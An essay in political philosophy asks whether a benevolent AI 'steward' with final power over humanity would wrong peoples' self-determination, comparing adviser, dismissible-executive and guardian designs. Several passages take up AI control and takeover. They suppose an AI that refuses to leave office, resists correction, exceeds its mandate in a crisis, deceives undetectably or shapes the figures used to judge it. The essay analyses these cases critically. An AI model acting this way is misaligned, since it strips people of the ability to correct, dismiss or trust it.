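Kolodny's complaint about inferiority, set out in *The Pecking Order* (2023), avoids the arithmetic in another way. As Pettit reports the theory, one person is subordinate to another who has more power over her, more power over third parties, or more unmerited regard, if this disparity shows in how they treat each other. For example, the stronger person may use or relish the power, or the weaker may fear it or feel grateful that it goes unused. Such a relation is much less objectionable if it is brief, limited or easy to leave.

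A state's power is none of these. Kolodny doesn't think a state can be anybody's superior, but he points out that the state "is, when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people", so citizens could be subordinate to their officials. Democracy helps by giving everyone the same opportunity to influence what officials do. If a decision goes against me, "there's no one to whom I can point" as having had more say than I did. Having only one eight-billionth of the say is not an insult if everyone else has the same share.

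Kolodny therefore has a very good answer to the dilution objection, but with an autonomous steward there is no person whom anyone could point to as a superior. Everyone has the same opportunity to influence it, whether that is a lot or none. If a company's directors controlled the steward, everyone else would have an obvious complaint, since the directors would rank above them. But Pettit notes that Kolodny leaves open whether equal influence is strictly necessary if officials meet enough of his other conditions, such as using their power only for impersonal reasons and answering to the citizens.

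Pettit thinks this theory is too forgiving even when applied to human beings. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, the law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If he regretted that power and had only goodwill towards her, she would no longer be his subordinate in Kolodny's sense. For Pettit, he would still dominate her until the law changed.

There is another problem with exempting the steward. Kolodny traces the human dislike of inferiority back to the pecking orders of social animals. People who met a talking machine that outdid them at everything might well react as they would to a superior, by flattering it, resenting it or competing for its approval. Kolodny could reply that they were mistaken about what it was. But if his theory rests partly on how social animals respond to rank, he should take some account of what triggers that response.

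### Colonies without cruelty

All these answers are attempts to find something that each person loses. Philosophers who write about colonialism have also asked whether some political relations are wrong no matter how much the weaker side benefits. Most real colonies are of little help with that question because their rulers treated people cruelly. In the Congo Free State, the private property of King Leopold II of Belgium, officials held men's families hostage until the men delivered their quota of wild rubber, and up to half the population died. *What's (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism* distinguishes the fundamental wrong of colonialism from what is wrong with it per se. Only the wrong per se is relevant to the steward, because we have assumed that the steward is not cruel.

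Under Allen Buchanan's theory, which Stilz discusses, a steward that treated people well could probably rule legitimately. Buchanan thinks a state may rule if it does a credible job of protecting basic human rights by means that respect those rights. They include life, subsistence, fair trials, free expression and freedom from religious persecution, and he doesn't always require democracy. He also thinks a state isn't legitimate if it came into being by unjustly displacing a legitimate one. A steward would fail that condition if it had seized power from working democracies, but might meet it if governments had handed their decisions over.

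Stilz objects that this gives Buchanan too little basis for objecting to a reformed empire. The League of Nations introduced such a reform in 1919 with the Mandate System. The powers that took over certain territories were supposed to govern them in the inhabitants' interest and report to a commission every year. Stilz says that even if the reforms had fully succeeded, a people under foreign rule would still have had an objection. She argues that Buchanan treats citizens only as "takers", who receive good or bad government, when they also have an interest in being "makers" of the institutions they live under.

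In *What's Wrong with Colonialism*, the political theorist Lea Ypi argues that colonialism is wrong because it creates or maintains a political association that denies its members equal and reciprocal terms. One side may impose the association without the other's agreement, or make the rules once it exists. Her argument doesn't rely on a right to territory or on the claims of nations. In her analogy, your parents force you to marry a man who drinks and bullies you. They later admit their mistake, end the marriage and force you to marry someone richer, kinder and more handsome. Your life improves, but you still had no say in whom you married.

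On this account, a steward that replaced a cruel dictator would still wrong the dictator's subjects, even if it enforced only the terms that peoples ought to have agreed on. Following Kant, Ypi thinks peoples with conflicting claims have a duty to form a common political association, so governments that refused to settle the climate problem together might be in the wrong. But nobody may force peoples into one, because that would destroy the equality that makes the association worth having.

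Even if every government signed a treaty accepting the steward, it would matter whether they understood it. Ypi describes the Treaty of Waitangi, the agreement between Maori chiefs and a representative of Queen Victoria that led to Britain's annexation of New Zealand. The chiefs ceded sovereignty in the English text, but in the Maori text they gave up "the government over their land" and kept the full exercise of their chieftainship. Following Kant, she holds that such a contract mustn't exploit the other side's ignorance. A steward could draft an honest treaty whose consequences no human negotiator could follow. Even a well-understood treaty wouldn't be enough for Ypi if it ended the parties' say over later rules, because she thinks members must remain equal authors of those rules.

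### Whose will the steward ignores

Valentini thinks Ypi's account depends on an ambiguity. She imagines Sweden taking over Canada peacefully but without asking, governing it justly and giving every Canadian an equal vote. If this wrongs anyone, it must wrong either the individual Canadians or Canada as a collective agent.

If an AI steward wrongs individuals because they never consented to its rule, then Norway wrongs its citizens too, since hardly any of them consented to its government. A policeman also doesn't need an attacker's consent to order him to stop. If governments instead had to follow every citizen's will, no democracy would qualify, because majorities regularly outvote minorities.

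If the victim is the collective, then nobody may take control of a tyranny without the tyranny's permission, even if its subjects would welcome the change. Valentini argues that this can't be right if collectives matter only because of the legitimate interests of individuals. She concludes that a takeover that makes a society more just can't be wrong in this way.

One way to explain the remaining discomfort about Canada is to dismiss it as a habit. Real takeovers are violent and greedy, so people have learned to condemn takeovers in general, even in an example with everything bad removed. Discomfort about the steward could have the same source, since every powerful ruler that people know of has been human. But Valentini's Sweden gives the Canadians a vote, which the steward does not give humanity. One can therefore accept her example as a reason to doubt that losing a separate state is wrong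 without doubting that it is wrong to lose any say at all.

On the other explanation, which Valentini treats as promising, individuals have further interests in their collectives. One is an interest in not being treated in ways that count as disrespectful where they live. Jumping a queue is disrespectful in Britain because people there accept a rule about queues. In a reasonably just country, people also accept rules about who makes public decisions, and an outsider who overrides those decisions disrespects everyone who accepts the rules.

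On this view, the steward would wrong the Danes by overruling their parliament, but it wouldn't wrong the North Koreans in the same way by overruling their government, even if it never let them set up a better one. Gädeke would reject this distinction, because the North Koreans also have the constitutive power she describes.

Whether this domination is wrong may also change with time. After two centuries of good government, people might generally accept a rule that the steward's decision is final. By Valentini's standard of respect, it would then be disrespectful for a parliament to defy the steward, just as it is disrespectful to jump a queue.

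### Whether it matters that people approve

Stilz develops the other interest, in being a maker. Equal votes aren't enough to satisfy it. France gave Algerians full citizenship in the 1950s, and Ireland sent members to the British Parliament from the Act of Union until independence, but many Algerians and Irish people still saw the government as alien. She argues that a state must be minimally just, which includes letting people form and express political opinions, and that its citizens must generally affirm their political cooperation. When both conditions are met, citizens experience their institutions as something they do together rather than something others impose on them.

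On Stilz's account, a conquest can therefore stop being wrong. American planters overthrew the Hawaiian monarchy in 1893, and the United States annexed the islands five years later. By the time Hawaii voted on statehood in the 1950s, discrimination had lessened, the planters had lost much of their power, and more than nine in ten voters said yes. She thinks such a change removes the reason for restoring independence.

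Stilz bases her account on the idea that citizens keep their state going by paying taxes, obeying the law and cooperating with officials, and that willing cooperation makes the state partly their own work. This complicates the comparison of a popular steward to the government of Hawaii and an unpopular one to British rule in Ireland. If the steward could run ports, courts and power stations with machines and didn't need anyone's help, its subjects would have no joint work to affirm. They might be delighted with it, but they would be like hotel guests, who benefit from the hotel without helping to run it.

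It also matters where their approval came from. Stilz says that cooperation doesn't express people's wills if it results only from manipulation or duress. A steward would know better than any government how to make itself liked, and it could do this with true statements and good services. Nobody has a clear test for when that becomes manipulation. In an interview, *Territoriality, Sovereignty and Secession*, Stilz puts the requirement differently, saying that a state must represent its subjects' shared political will. A steward would find that harder to achieve than popularity, since people may like a ruler's decisions without having formed any will together.

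### The argument from unpreparedness

Colonial governments often defended their rule by saying that their subjects weren't ready to govern themselves. The League of Nations' Covenant referred to peoples not yet able to stand by themselves in the modern world. On 14 December 1960 the UN General Assembly rejected this reasoning in Resolution 1514. The vote was 89 to none, with Britain, France and the United States among the nine countries that abstained. The resolution declared, in words Ypi quotes, that "all peoples have an inalienable right to complete freedom". It added that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence".

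A steward could argue, as colonial powers did, that its subjects are less able to govern than it is, and it would have much better evidence. People in London and Paris were no cleverer than people in Accra or Algiers, and where a colony lacked trained administrators, that was often because the colonial power hadn't trained any. The Belgian Congo became independent in June 1960 with only a couple of dozen African university graduates. The steward really would be more capable than human beings, and no amount of schooling would close the gap.

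Whether the same objection applies to the steward depends on why unpreparedness was a bad excuse for colonial rule. One reason, suggested by the word "pretext", is that the government deciding whether a colony was ready usually profited from keeping it. This reason has much less force against the steward, which gains nothing from its position. It still has some force, because the steward would be judging its own case, and its subjects would be badly placed to find any subtle fault in its judgement. A second reason is that people can learn to govern only by governing. This applies fully to the steward, because a population that had decided nothing important for a century would be unprepared as a result of the steward's rule.

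The most general reason is that the right to self-government doesn't belong to whoever would govern best. If it did, a better-run country could rightly annex any poorly run one. A people only has to be able to run its affairs tolerably, not as well as the ablest available ruler could. Similarly, a patient can refuse an operation even if the surgeon is the best in the world. On this reading, Resolution 1514 applies to the steward as much as to an empire, because the steward's superiority shows only that humans would govern worse than it does, not that they can't govern.

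But the reading has a limit that hardly arose in 1960. A newly independent country's mistakes mainly harmed its own people, as a patient's mainly harm the patient, whereas a state that mishandles a dangerous technology may kill people everywhere. The resolution is therefore a poor basis for returning decisions about such technology to each people separately. It is a better basis for returning them to all peoples jointly, since together they would suffer most of the harm from their own mistakes. Whether that danger would be worth accepting also depends on what would happen without a steward.

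### How strong the complaint is

The accounts differ most on who is behind the steward and how people feel about it. The table excludes any benefits that might outweigh the wrong, and covers only a steward that protects basic human rights.

| Account | Autonomous steward that people accept | Autonomous steward that people resent | Steward that a few people direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan: basic rights | Wrong only if it unjustly displaced legitimate states | The same | The same |
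| Pettit: uncontrolled power | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Equal status | Doubtful | Doubtful | Clearly wrong |
| Kolodny: human superiors | No complaint about rank | No complaint about rank | Wrong, unless strong safeguards bind the few |
| Ypi: unequal terms | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Valentini: disrespect | Wrong only while people still treat their own just institutions as final | Wrong where a people's own institutions are reasonably just | The same as for an autonomous steward |
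| Stilz: makers | Perhaps not wrong, if the acceptance is genuine and people take part | Wrong | Depends on acceptance |

Pettit's complaint applies most strongly to an autonomous steward, because domination comes in degrees and nobody has ever had so much power subject to so little control. The complaint is strongest where the steward's rules shape people's work and property. Ypi also finds a wrong in every case, but she deliberately doesn't ask how serious it is compared with other wrongs, so we can't use her account to judge whether life under a kind steward is a grave injustice or a minor one.

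Stilz is more explicit about how strong a group's claim to govern itself is. The claim is very strong if the group is abused, has no vote and feels alienated. If the group is only alienated, and its rulers treat it justly and let it vote, its claim can justify imposing moderate burdens on others but perhaps not very heavy ones. People who resented the steward would fall somewhere between these cases. They would be treated well but have no vote, so their claim would be weaker than an abused group's but would still count.

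The hardest case is a steward that nearly everyone accepts. Pettit and Ypi would still object to it, but Stilz might not. Her view has the advantage of taking people's own attitudes seriously, and it would be strange to insist that eight billion contented people were seriously wronged without any of them noticing. But unlike the Hawaiians who voted for statehood, the steward's subjects have no chance to vote against the arrangement, so their acceptance may mean only that they have got used to something they can't change.

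## What collective self-determination would require under a steward

A vote on whether to keep the steward would show whether people accept it, but it wouldn't make them self-governing. The hollow democracies Ronzoni describes hold regular elections and still have little control over their affairs. Political theorists have proposed several further conditions for self-government, but they were writing about states, companies and empires, so the conditions need some adjustment to apply to an AI steward.

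### Terms that people impose on power

Pettit requires a government to act on terms that all its citizens go along with imposing on it. He doesn't think it is enough to follow the majority. Nearly every country has fixed minorities, and a member of a religious minority might lose every vote on schools or marriage for her whole life. The majority's government would be as alien to her as a foreign one. (He leaves out anyone who claims to be special, because a person who denies that others are his equals has no good ground for claiming a share of control himself.)

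Citizens find such terms by arguing. Someone who wants a new tax has to defend it to people who would rather not pay, so she appeals to standards they might share, such as fairness, prosperity or the rule of law. Pettit expects a common stock of standards to build up over a long period of debate and compromise. Officials who promote policies that break these standards face opposition and lose their posts, which is how citizens impose the standards. Usually many policies will meet the standards, and the government must choose among them by a process that meets them too. A minister may have some discretion over where to put a new hospital, for example, but can't sell the decision to the highest bidder.

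A steward that always followed these standards would still fail Pettit's condition, because people couldn't force it to comply. Even without a steward, the condition would be hard to meet for the whole world, because peoples have had much less practice arguing with each other than fellow citizens have.

### Protected choices and the capacity to use them

A ruler could accept common terms and still leave a people very little to decide. Pettit guards against this with the sovereign liberties, which are the choices that all peoples can make at the same time. He models them on a person's basic liberties, and they would presumably include how each people runs its schools and courts.

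Under the Westphalian treaties of 1648, princes could do largely as they wished within their own borders. Pettit thinks a free people today can claim much less. It may not oppress its own members or recklessly add to the spread of antibiotic-resistant bacteria. These limits also have to change with technology. A country's laboratory work became a legitimate concern of other countries once an accident there could start an epidemic on another continent. As more technologies become dangerous to outsiders, a steward could take over one subject after another and truthfully say each time that no people had a right to decide it alone.

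It therefore matters who defines the sovereign liberties. Pettit wants an international order to help define them, protect them, and perhaps give poorer peoples the means to use them. A steward could protect the liberties and provide those means. But if it also decided which matters were each people's to control, their liberties would extend only as far as the steward thought they should.

A protected choice is of little use to a government that can't carry it out. On a negative conception of sovereignty, a state is sovereign if nobody interferes with it. In *Two conceptions of state sovereignty and their implications for global institutional design* (2012), Ronzoni proposes a positive conception, on which a state must also be able to solve problems at home and have real options on many national questions.

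Suppose the voters of two neighbouring countries both want to tax company profits at 30 per cent. Both governments fear that firms will move next door, so they undercut each other until both charge 12 per cent. Nobody has interfered with either country, yet neither can have the tax its voters want. If a common authority forbade rates below 25 per cent, each country would have fewer formal options, but it could actually charge 30 per cent, because a firm that left would save at most 5 points of tax instead of 18.

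Ronzoni concludes that states now need supranational institutions with limited but significant sovereign powers. In her more recent article, she cites the economist Dani Rodrik, who argues that democracy, national independence and fully globalised markets can't all coexist. Both would rather restrain the markets. A steward could do that very quickly, so it might well give peoples more positive sovereignty than they have now.

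But Ronzoni also insists that the common institutions must not take over the powers of states. A steward that enforced a minimum tax would let each people set its own rate above it. If the steward instead calculated the best rate for every country, they would have nothing left to decide, and within a generation a finance ministry might have nobody who knew how to write a tax law.

### Agenda, understanding and equal relations

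In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the political scientist Robert Dahl held that a democratic process requires equal votes, a real chance to take part and the inclusion of nearly all adults. He also required that citizens have final control of the agenda and what he called enlightened understanding.

Control of the agenda means that citizens choose which matters they decide. Under Poynings' Law of 1494, the Irish Parliament could consider only bills that the English king and his council had approved. Its members could reject all of these bills, but they couldn't vote on any others. Parliaments under the steward could debate any subject, but the steward would decide which of their resolutions on war, climate, trade and technology took effect.

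Enlightened understanding means that citizens have a good and equal opportunity to find out which choice would serve them best. Dahl didn't require them to understand everything their government does. The danger is that neither citizens nor any experts they could question would understand even the main decisions. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics and science. People in that position could have full legal control of the agenda without knowing what to put on it. Ronzoni similarly thinks that a republic works only if citizens can see fairly easily how it makes decisions and how they could change them.

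Iris Marion Young, a political philosopher who drew on Pettit, added a condition about relations between peoples. In an essay on self-determination from the early 2000s, she used the case of the Skull Valley Band of Goshutes, a small Native American community in Utah that had agreed to let electricity companies store nuclear waste on its reservation, which Utah's government tried to stop. If self-determination means non-interference, the band could do as it liked on its own land, whatever the risk to its neighbours. Young thought that people affected by a decision have a claim to be heard and to negotiate over it, but that neither side should be able to dictate the outcome.

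The steward would stop large states from dictating to small ones, and it might run negotiations between Utah and the Goshutes more fairly than any court has. But it could also end any negotiation by imposing a result, so every people would still face one party that could dictate terms to them.

### A ruler with no home to return to

An empire's home population gives it a motive to exploit its colonies, as Priestley said of Parliament's taxes on America, but that population has also helped colonies become free. British merchants who were losing their American trade petitioned against the Stamp Act. In January 1961, after six years of war, about three-quarters of voters in a French referendum backed self-determination for Algeria. A steward has no taxpayers or voters at home who might turn against ruling others because of the expense or out of shame.

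A steward also has no territory to withdraw to. When an empire leaves, its soldiers and officials go home and the new state takes over their buildings. A steward would operate in everyone's ports, banks and power stations. People would have to win independence from it one subject at a time, such as trade policy or the licensing of new machines, and they would need staff who could do the work. Positive sovereignty therefore matters even more under a steward than under a foreign state.

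Finally, a steward might have no interests opposed to anyone's. That would remove the main reason for fearing a foreign ruler, which is why passing Pettit's tough-luck test would show so little. It would also remove a source of bargaining power. In the 1970s Iceland, which had no army, extended its fishing limits against Britain's wishes. Britain gave way in 1976, after Iceland threatened to close the base at Keflavík, which the Western allies needed. If a steward needed nothing from people, they could not put pressure on it in this way.

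### Four designs

How far people could govern themselves alongside a very capable AI depends on its powers. The table compares four hypothetical AIs, all competent and well-meaning: an adviser, an executive that humans can dismiss, a guardian that may only block catastrophes, and the steward with final power.

| Design | Common terms | Protected choices | Capacity to use them | Agenda and understanding | Nobody can dictate |
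|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | People can impose them | As secure as states make them | May decay as people rely on advice | At risk, because it selects the options | The adviser can't, but strong states still can |
| Dismissible executive | People can impose them if dismissal works | Secure if dismissal works | Likely to decay | Depends on whether people can judge its work | True only while dismissal works |
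| Guardian | Only if people control its mandate | Mostly secure, if its mandate stays narrow | Mostly kept | People keep the agenda outside its mandate | False where it can veto |
| Steward | People can't impose them | Secure only while it chooses | Kept only if it leaves work to people | It has the last word on the agenda | False |

Even if people can ignore an adviser, it influences their decisions by choosing what to mention. If there are fifty ways to reform a pension system and the adviser presents three, parliament votes freely, but only among options the adviser selected. Human civil servants shorten lists too, though a minister can usually find someone else who understands the omitted options. Pettit doesn't count honest advice as alien control, but deceit counts as interference, so an adviser that could deceive everyone without their finding out would have power over them even if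 it always told the truth.

Tony Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* discusses a court case that shows how an adviser can remain just an adviser. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit further crimes, although its maker kept the method secret. The court required warnings about the program's limits and ruled that the scores could inform a sentence but not determine it. Rost thinks this distinction can hold as long as judges can form their own view. A judge who had always found the program right but could never see why would have little reason to go against it.

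An executive makes decisions itself, so people must be able to judge its work and replace it. Central banks work roughly this way. They publish minutes, their governors answer questions from legislators, and politicians choose the next governor. The dismissal rules matter a great deal. In a world assembly of 300 members where motions need 200 votes, 101 loyal members can keep the executive in office indefinitely if it stays until the assembly votes it out, whereas 101 opponents can remove it if its mandate lapses unless the assembly votes to renew it.

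The assembly might have the votes to dismiss the executive but not dare to use them, because nobody else could run the electricity grid the next morning. Human staff could keep the threat of dismissal credible by running each service without the AI for a few weeks every year, much as hospitals test their emergency generators. The public would have to put up with worse service in those weeks.

Even then, the executive might refuse to leave. In a grave emergency, Rome could appoint a dictator with full authority for at most six months. Cincinnatus, who took the post in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost points out that such men lived in a society that expected them to step down and could punish them if they didn't. An AI clever enough to keep its post might leave only because it agreed with the rules. People could then dismiss it only with its permission, which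 would put them in the position of the kind master's slave. This design meets the conditions only if people can dismiss the AI even when it wants to stay.

A guardian would leave far more decisions to people. It wouldn't set taxes or settle trade disputes, and would act only to prevent catastrophes, such as the release of an engineered plague. Releasing a plague isn't among any people's sovereign liberties, so preventing it takes away nothing that a people could claim. Yet Pettit rejects even a benevolent world policeman, and a guardian strong enough to prevent every catastrophe could also block choices that peoples are entitled to make.

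The guardian's mandate would also tend to grow. Rost describes three ways the mandate of a superintelligent authority could expand. Legislatures that admired its work might give it responsibility for more subjects, each time by a proper vote. It might exceed its powers in a crisis and win approval afterwards because it had saved lives. The boundaries of its mandate might also be vague. For example, to prevent an engineered plague, it might need to block the sale of certain equipment, then certain experiments, and perhaps eventually the teaching of certain techniques.

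The European Union has a procedure for disputes of this kind. If national parliaments holding a third of the votes object within eight weeks that a draft law belongs at national level, the European Commission must review the draft, though it may keep it. Parliaments first reached that threshold in 2012, when twelve objected to a draft regulation on the right to take collective action such as strikes. The Commission rejected their objection but withdrew the draft, saying that governments didn't support it. A guardian that reviewed complaints about its own powers would likewise have the last word. An independent court might do better if the guardian had to obey it. People could also keep the right to amend the list of catastrophes, but amendments should need very wide agreement, because a majority might remove a danger that mainly threatened a minority.

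A steward with final power can't meet the conditions about common terms and the agenda. It might appear to meet the others for centuries by leaving schools and local taxes alone, encouraging people to keep their skills, and patiently mediating their disputes. People would enjoy much of what self-determination is supposed to bring for as long as the steward allowed it.

### Rost's evaluation of limited AI authority

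Rost examines in detail a design that falls between the dismissible executive and the guardian. A superintelligent system has authority over a defined field, such as watching for threats to humanity's survival or checking whether states keep their treaties. States retain all other powers, human institutions can suspend or dissolve the system, and its mandate needs regular renewal. Rost assumes that the system is at least trying to do its job. He applies six criteria from political theory and AI safety, and considers a proposal inadequate if it fails any one of them.

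| Criterion | Main problem | What might repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can't assess reasons that they can't follow | Only new political theory |
| Non-domination | People can't effectively contest a ruler that far outperforms them | Only new political theory |
| Subsidiarity (leaving decisions at the lowest level that can take them well) | The system's mandate keeps growing | Better institutions, such as limits that independent reviewers enforce |
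| Resilience | Everything depends on one system that may fail | Better institutions, such as several systems that check each other |
| Accountability | Overseers can't judge its explanations or make penalties stick | Technical progress, at least in part |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown) | It may resist | Technical progress, though nobody has shown how |

Rost calls the first four failures structural because he expects them to persist however engineers build the system. His analysis is most useful in explaining why several safeguards would fail together. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governor and appoint someone else. With a vastly more capable system, both questioning and penalties depend on overseers being able to judge what it is doing, so if they can't, they lose both safeguards at once.

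The problem with legitimacy depends on why people can't follow the system's reasons. A judge's 200-page opinion is hard to read, but a determined citizen could understand it. An AI's reasoning may be obscure only because researchers lack the tools to read it, or it may contain steps that no human could follow even if all of it were visible. Rost expects the latter, because a system that kept to reasoning humans could understand would lose its advantage. That argument seems too quick, since checking a plan is often much easier than finding one, and people can follow proofs that they would never have discovered. Rost accepts that if the difficulty is only a lack of tools, technical progress could solve the legitimacy problem.

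People could also judge the system by its results, without following its reasons, as they judge a central bank by the rate of inflation. Rost thinks this is the most promising basis for the system's authority. But when a ruler affects everything, it is hard to know what would have happened without it. The system could also influence the figures people used to judge it, and it might be the only one able to tell whether those figures still measured anything people cared about.

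Rost's treatment of non-domination is less convincing. He puts it among the problems that need new theory, but thinks technical progress might solve corrigibility, perhaps through a system that couldn't get round its limits however clever it was. If engineers built such a system, and people shared control of its limits, they could stop it even if it resisted. Under Pettit's existing theory, that would count as control. If engineers can't build one, the system dominates under the same theory. The problem therefore seems to need a remedy rather than a new theory. Rost's worry still applies in one respect, since people with a reliable switch might not know when to use it.

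A supporter of AI rule could object that a superhuman ruler was bound to do badly on criteria from democratic theory. Rost replies that not every unelected body does badly on them. Central banks, for instance, do fairly well on accountability.

### Whether a worldwide vote could authorise the steward

Supporters of a steward with final power might try to make up for its defects by asking everyone to approve it first. Suppose every adult on earth could vote, the count was honest, and 70 per cent said yes.

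The other 30 per cent would include whole countries. The ten most populous countries contain well over half the world's people, so a large enough majority in those ten could impose the steward on everyone else. The rules might also require a majority in most countries, as Switzerland requires a majority in most of its cantons to amend its constitution. That would help small states, but it wouldn't help the Roma, who are a minority in every country where they live. Some minorities might vote enthusiastically for the steward because they trusted it more than they trusted the majority in their own country. Still, Pettit asks for terms that everyone who accepts that they aren't special goes along with, and a person who accepts this about herself can still vote against a steward.

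Dahl's conditions would also be hard to meet in a referendum on AI rule. Somebody has to write the question, and voters have to understand what a yes vote would mean. An AI capable of ruling the world would presumably be the most persuasive campaigner, and perhaps the only one able to explain what its rule would involve.

The result would also lose force with time. About 130 million children are born each year, so after thirty years more than three billion people would be living under a ruler they had never voted on. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about nineteen years, and he concluded that every constitution should lapse after that time. James Madison replied that people would have little respect for a government that kept expiring, and that later generations inherit improvements as well as burdens.

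Madison had the stronger argument about constitutions, because the living can amend or overthrow an old one, so their silence is some evidence that they accept it. This argument fails for a steward that nobody can remove, since its subjects would have to keep it whatever they thought. Jefferson's complaint therefore applies more strongly to the steward than to the constitutions he was writing about.

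Dahl held that citizens may delegate decisions to experts, but only if they can take those decisions back. The Roman jurist Ulpian wrote that the emperor's will had the force of law because the people had conferred all their power on him. Medieval lawyers argued over whether the people had given this power away for good or had only granted its use, in which case they could reclaim it.

In 1660 an assembly of Danish nobles, clergy and townsmen gave up its control over the crown. The king then took absolute power, which his successors held until 1848. Their government was sometimes enlightened, and in 1788 it began to free peasants from a law that tied them to the estates where they were born. But a Dane born in 1700 had no more say in who governed him than if a foreign army had installed the king. He could at least hope that a later king would give up the power, as Frederick VII did, whereas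 an AI steward might have no successors.

A steward could promise to hold another vote every twenty years and step down if it lost. If people could enforce the promise, the steward would be an executive with a long term whom they could dismiss. If they couldn't, each vote would happen only because the steward allowed it. A worldwide vote can therefore authorise a power that people can take back, but it can't make them free under a power they can't take back. The vote might still affect how badly the steward had wronged them. Someone whose parents chose the steward after an open debate has less to complain of than someone whose parents had it imposed on them without warning.

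### Calls for human control in late 2026

On 25 November 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a public dispute among AI companies over whether humans should willingly step aside for AI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro reports that he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, had already called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea".

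On 30 November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay arguing for individual agency, freedom and "humanity's control over its own future". Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards in place before each increase.

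British Prime Minister Andy Burnham urged nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He also proposed four guardrails, set out in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). AI should do what "we" want, and "we" should be able to step in when it goes wrong. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good.

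Suppose five directors of one company command an AI that can overrule every government. They understand it, it obeys them, and they can switch it off. Humans would then control the AI, as Burnham's principle requires. It would also do what "we" want, if "we" means the directors. They could meet the remaining guardrails by publishing the risks, admitting inspectors and using the AI to cure diseases. But nobody else would have set the terms on which it governed or be able to dismiss it.

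Some of the statements require more than human control. Burnham also said that elected governments must shape AI's future, which would exclude rule by the five directors but not by one elected government that ruled everyone else through an AI. Amodei's statement comes closest to the conditions for self-determination, although "legitimate democratic processes" doesn't specify whose processes should govern a system that affects the whole world. OpenAI's phrase would exclude rule by a few if "humanity" means everyone, but under its proposal the companies would be the ones to agree on the limits.

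Those limits would narrow the gap in ability that Rost sees as the source of the problem. People can more easily dismiss an AI that isn't far cleverer than they are. But a smaller gap would also strengthen the control of whoever directs the system, whether that is a world assembly or a board of five people.

Amodei complained that unnamed rivals were using phrases such as "human control and agency" for commercial and political positioning without changing much about what they build. He competes with them, so he isn't a neutral judge. It would also be unfair to judge short public statements about an urgent danger as theories of self-government. Self-determination requires some human control, since people can't impose terms on an AI that nobody can stop, but it also requires much more. If five people in California could switch off an AI, a farmer in Peru would have no more say over it than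 if nobody could. She might have a better chance of gaining a say later, because those five people could quarrel, grow old or lose a court case.

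## Whether a steward would leave humanity less dominated than rival states do

Even without an AI steward, others have power over the farmer in Peru. One trading company buys nearly all the coffee in her valley, a bank holds the mortgage on her land, and her government has to keep on good terms with foreign creditors and countries with far larger armies. A steward might free her from all of these powers. It would still be her master, but republicans who want to minimize domination can't reject the exchange without considering how dominated she is now.

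### The republican case for a steward

Around 1312 the poet Dante Alighieri argued that the whole world should have one ruler, as Koenig-Archibugi (2024) recounts in *The Universal Republic*. Dante held that humanity's task is to gain ever deeper knowledge, which requires peace, and that peace requires somebody wise and disinterested to decide the matters that concern everyone. He thought such a ruler would be disinterested because a monarch whose realm ends only at the ocean has nothing left to want. Human emperors have never lived up to this, but an AI steward might, since it has no rivals to fear or children to enrich.

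A republican defender of the steward would begin with how much domination already exists. Most people live under governments they can't vote out. Armies and militias hold whole provinces at their mercy, and companies that can leave a country have power over its laws. Lovett (2016) explains in *Should Republicans be Cosmopolitans?* how poverty adds to this. People don't value freedom from domination above food or medicine, so someone who can't otherwise feed her family may reasonably take a job in a sweatshop or cross a border illegally to find work, although either choice puts her under a boss's arbitrary power. Inequality has a similar effect. When the better-off raise the level of schooling everyone regards as the minimum, poorer people will accept more domination to keep up.

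A steward could guarantee everyone's basic needs, so that nobody had to take a job to survive. It could disarm militias, stop states from threatening each other and tax companies wherever they moved. Humanity as a whole doesn't control its common affairs now, so a steward would not be taking that control away. For example, a voter in Tuvalu, which rising seas may flood, has no say in how much coal China or the United States burns. The citizens of a few strong democracies would lose real power, but they are a small part of the world's population.

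On Lovett's version of the republican principle, institutions should reduce domination "so far as this is feasible". Anyone who accepts this has to compare the total domination under the steward with the total under rival states, and can't reject the steward merely because it dominates. One could instead treat non-domination as a rule that nobody may become another's master, even to end worse domination elsewhere. That rule would exclude the steward without any comparison, but it would do nothing for the woman in the sweatshop. Pettit can't easily adopt it, because Lovett counts him among the republicans who judge institutions by how much domination they prevent.

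### Equal powers or a global sovereign

Wood (2015), in *Republican International Relations*, argues from republican premises that peoples can be free only if nations are roughly equal in power or a global sovereign stands over them. Pettit's 1997 book describes two ways to protect people from one another, and Wood applies them to states. Under reciprocal power, everyone becomes strong enough to fight off everyone else. Under constitutional provision, a common authority protects them all.

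Wood thinks equality between states would fail. Around 1700 the Scottish politician Andrew Fletcher proposed building forts in mountain passes, which could defend a country but couldn't be used to invade another. Wood objects that modern states would still have aircraft and ships, and might be more willing to send them abroad once fixed defences protected their own territory. Much of the research used to defend against cyberattacks also helps attackers. Even if no country could invade another, rich countries could still bully poor ones by withholding trade and investment. To equalise wealth as well, somebody would have to break up the large countries, and would therefore dominate every people that wanted to stay together.

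Wood thinks Kant's league of free states is better but still inadequate. Its members may leave at any time and may not coerce one another. Even if every state joined, sincerely believed in republican principles and behaved perfectly, he argues, the weak would have no guarantee, because nothing would compel the strong to keep behaving well. He compares the weak states to a slave whose master gives him great latitude.

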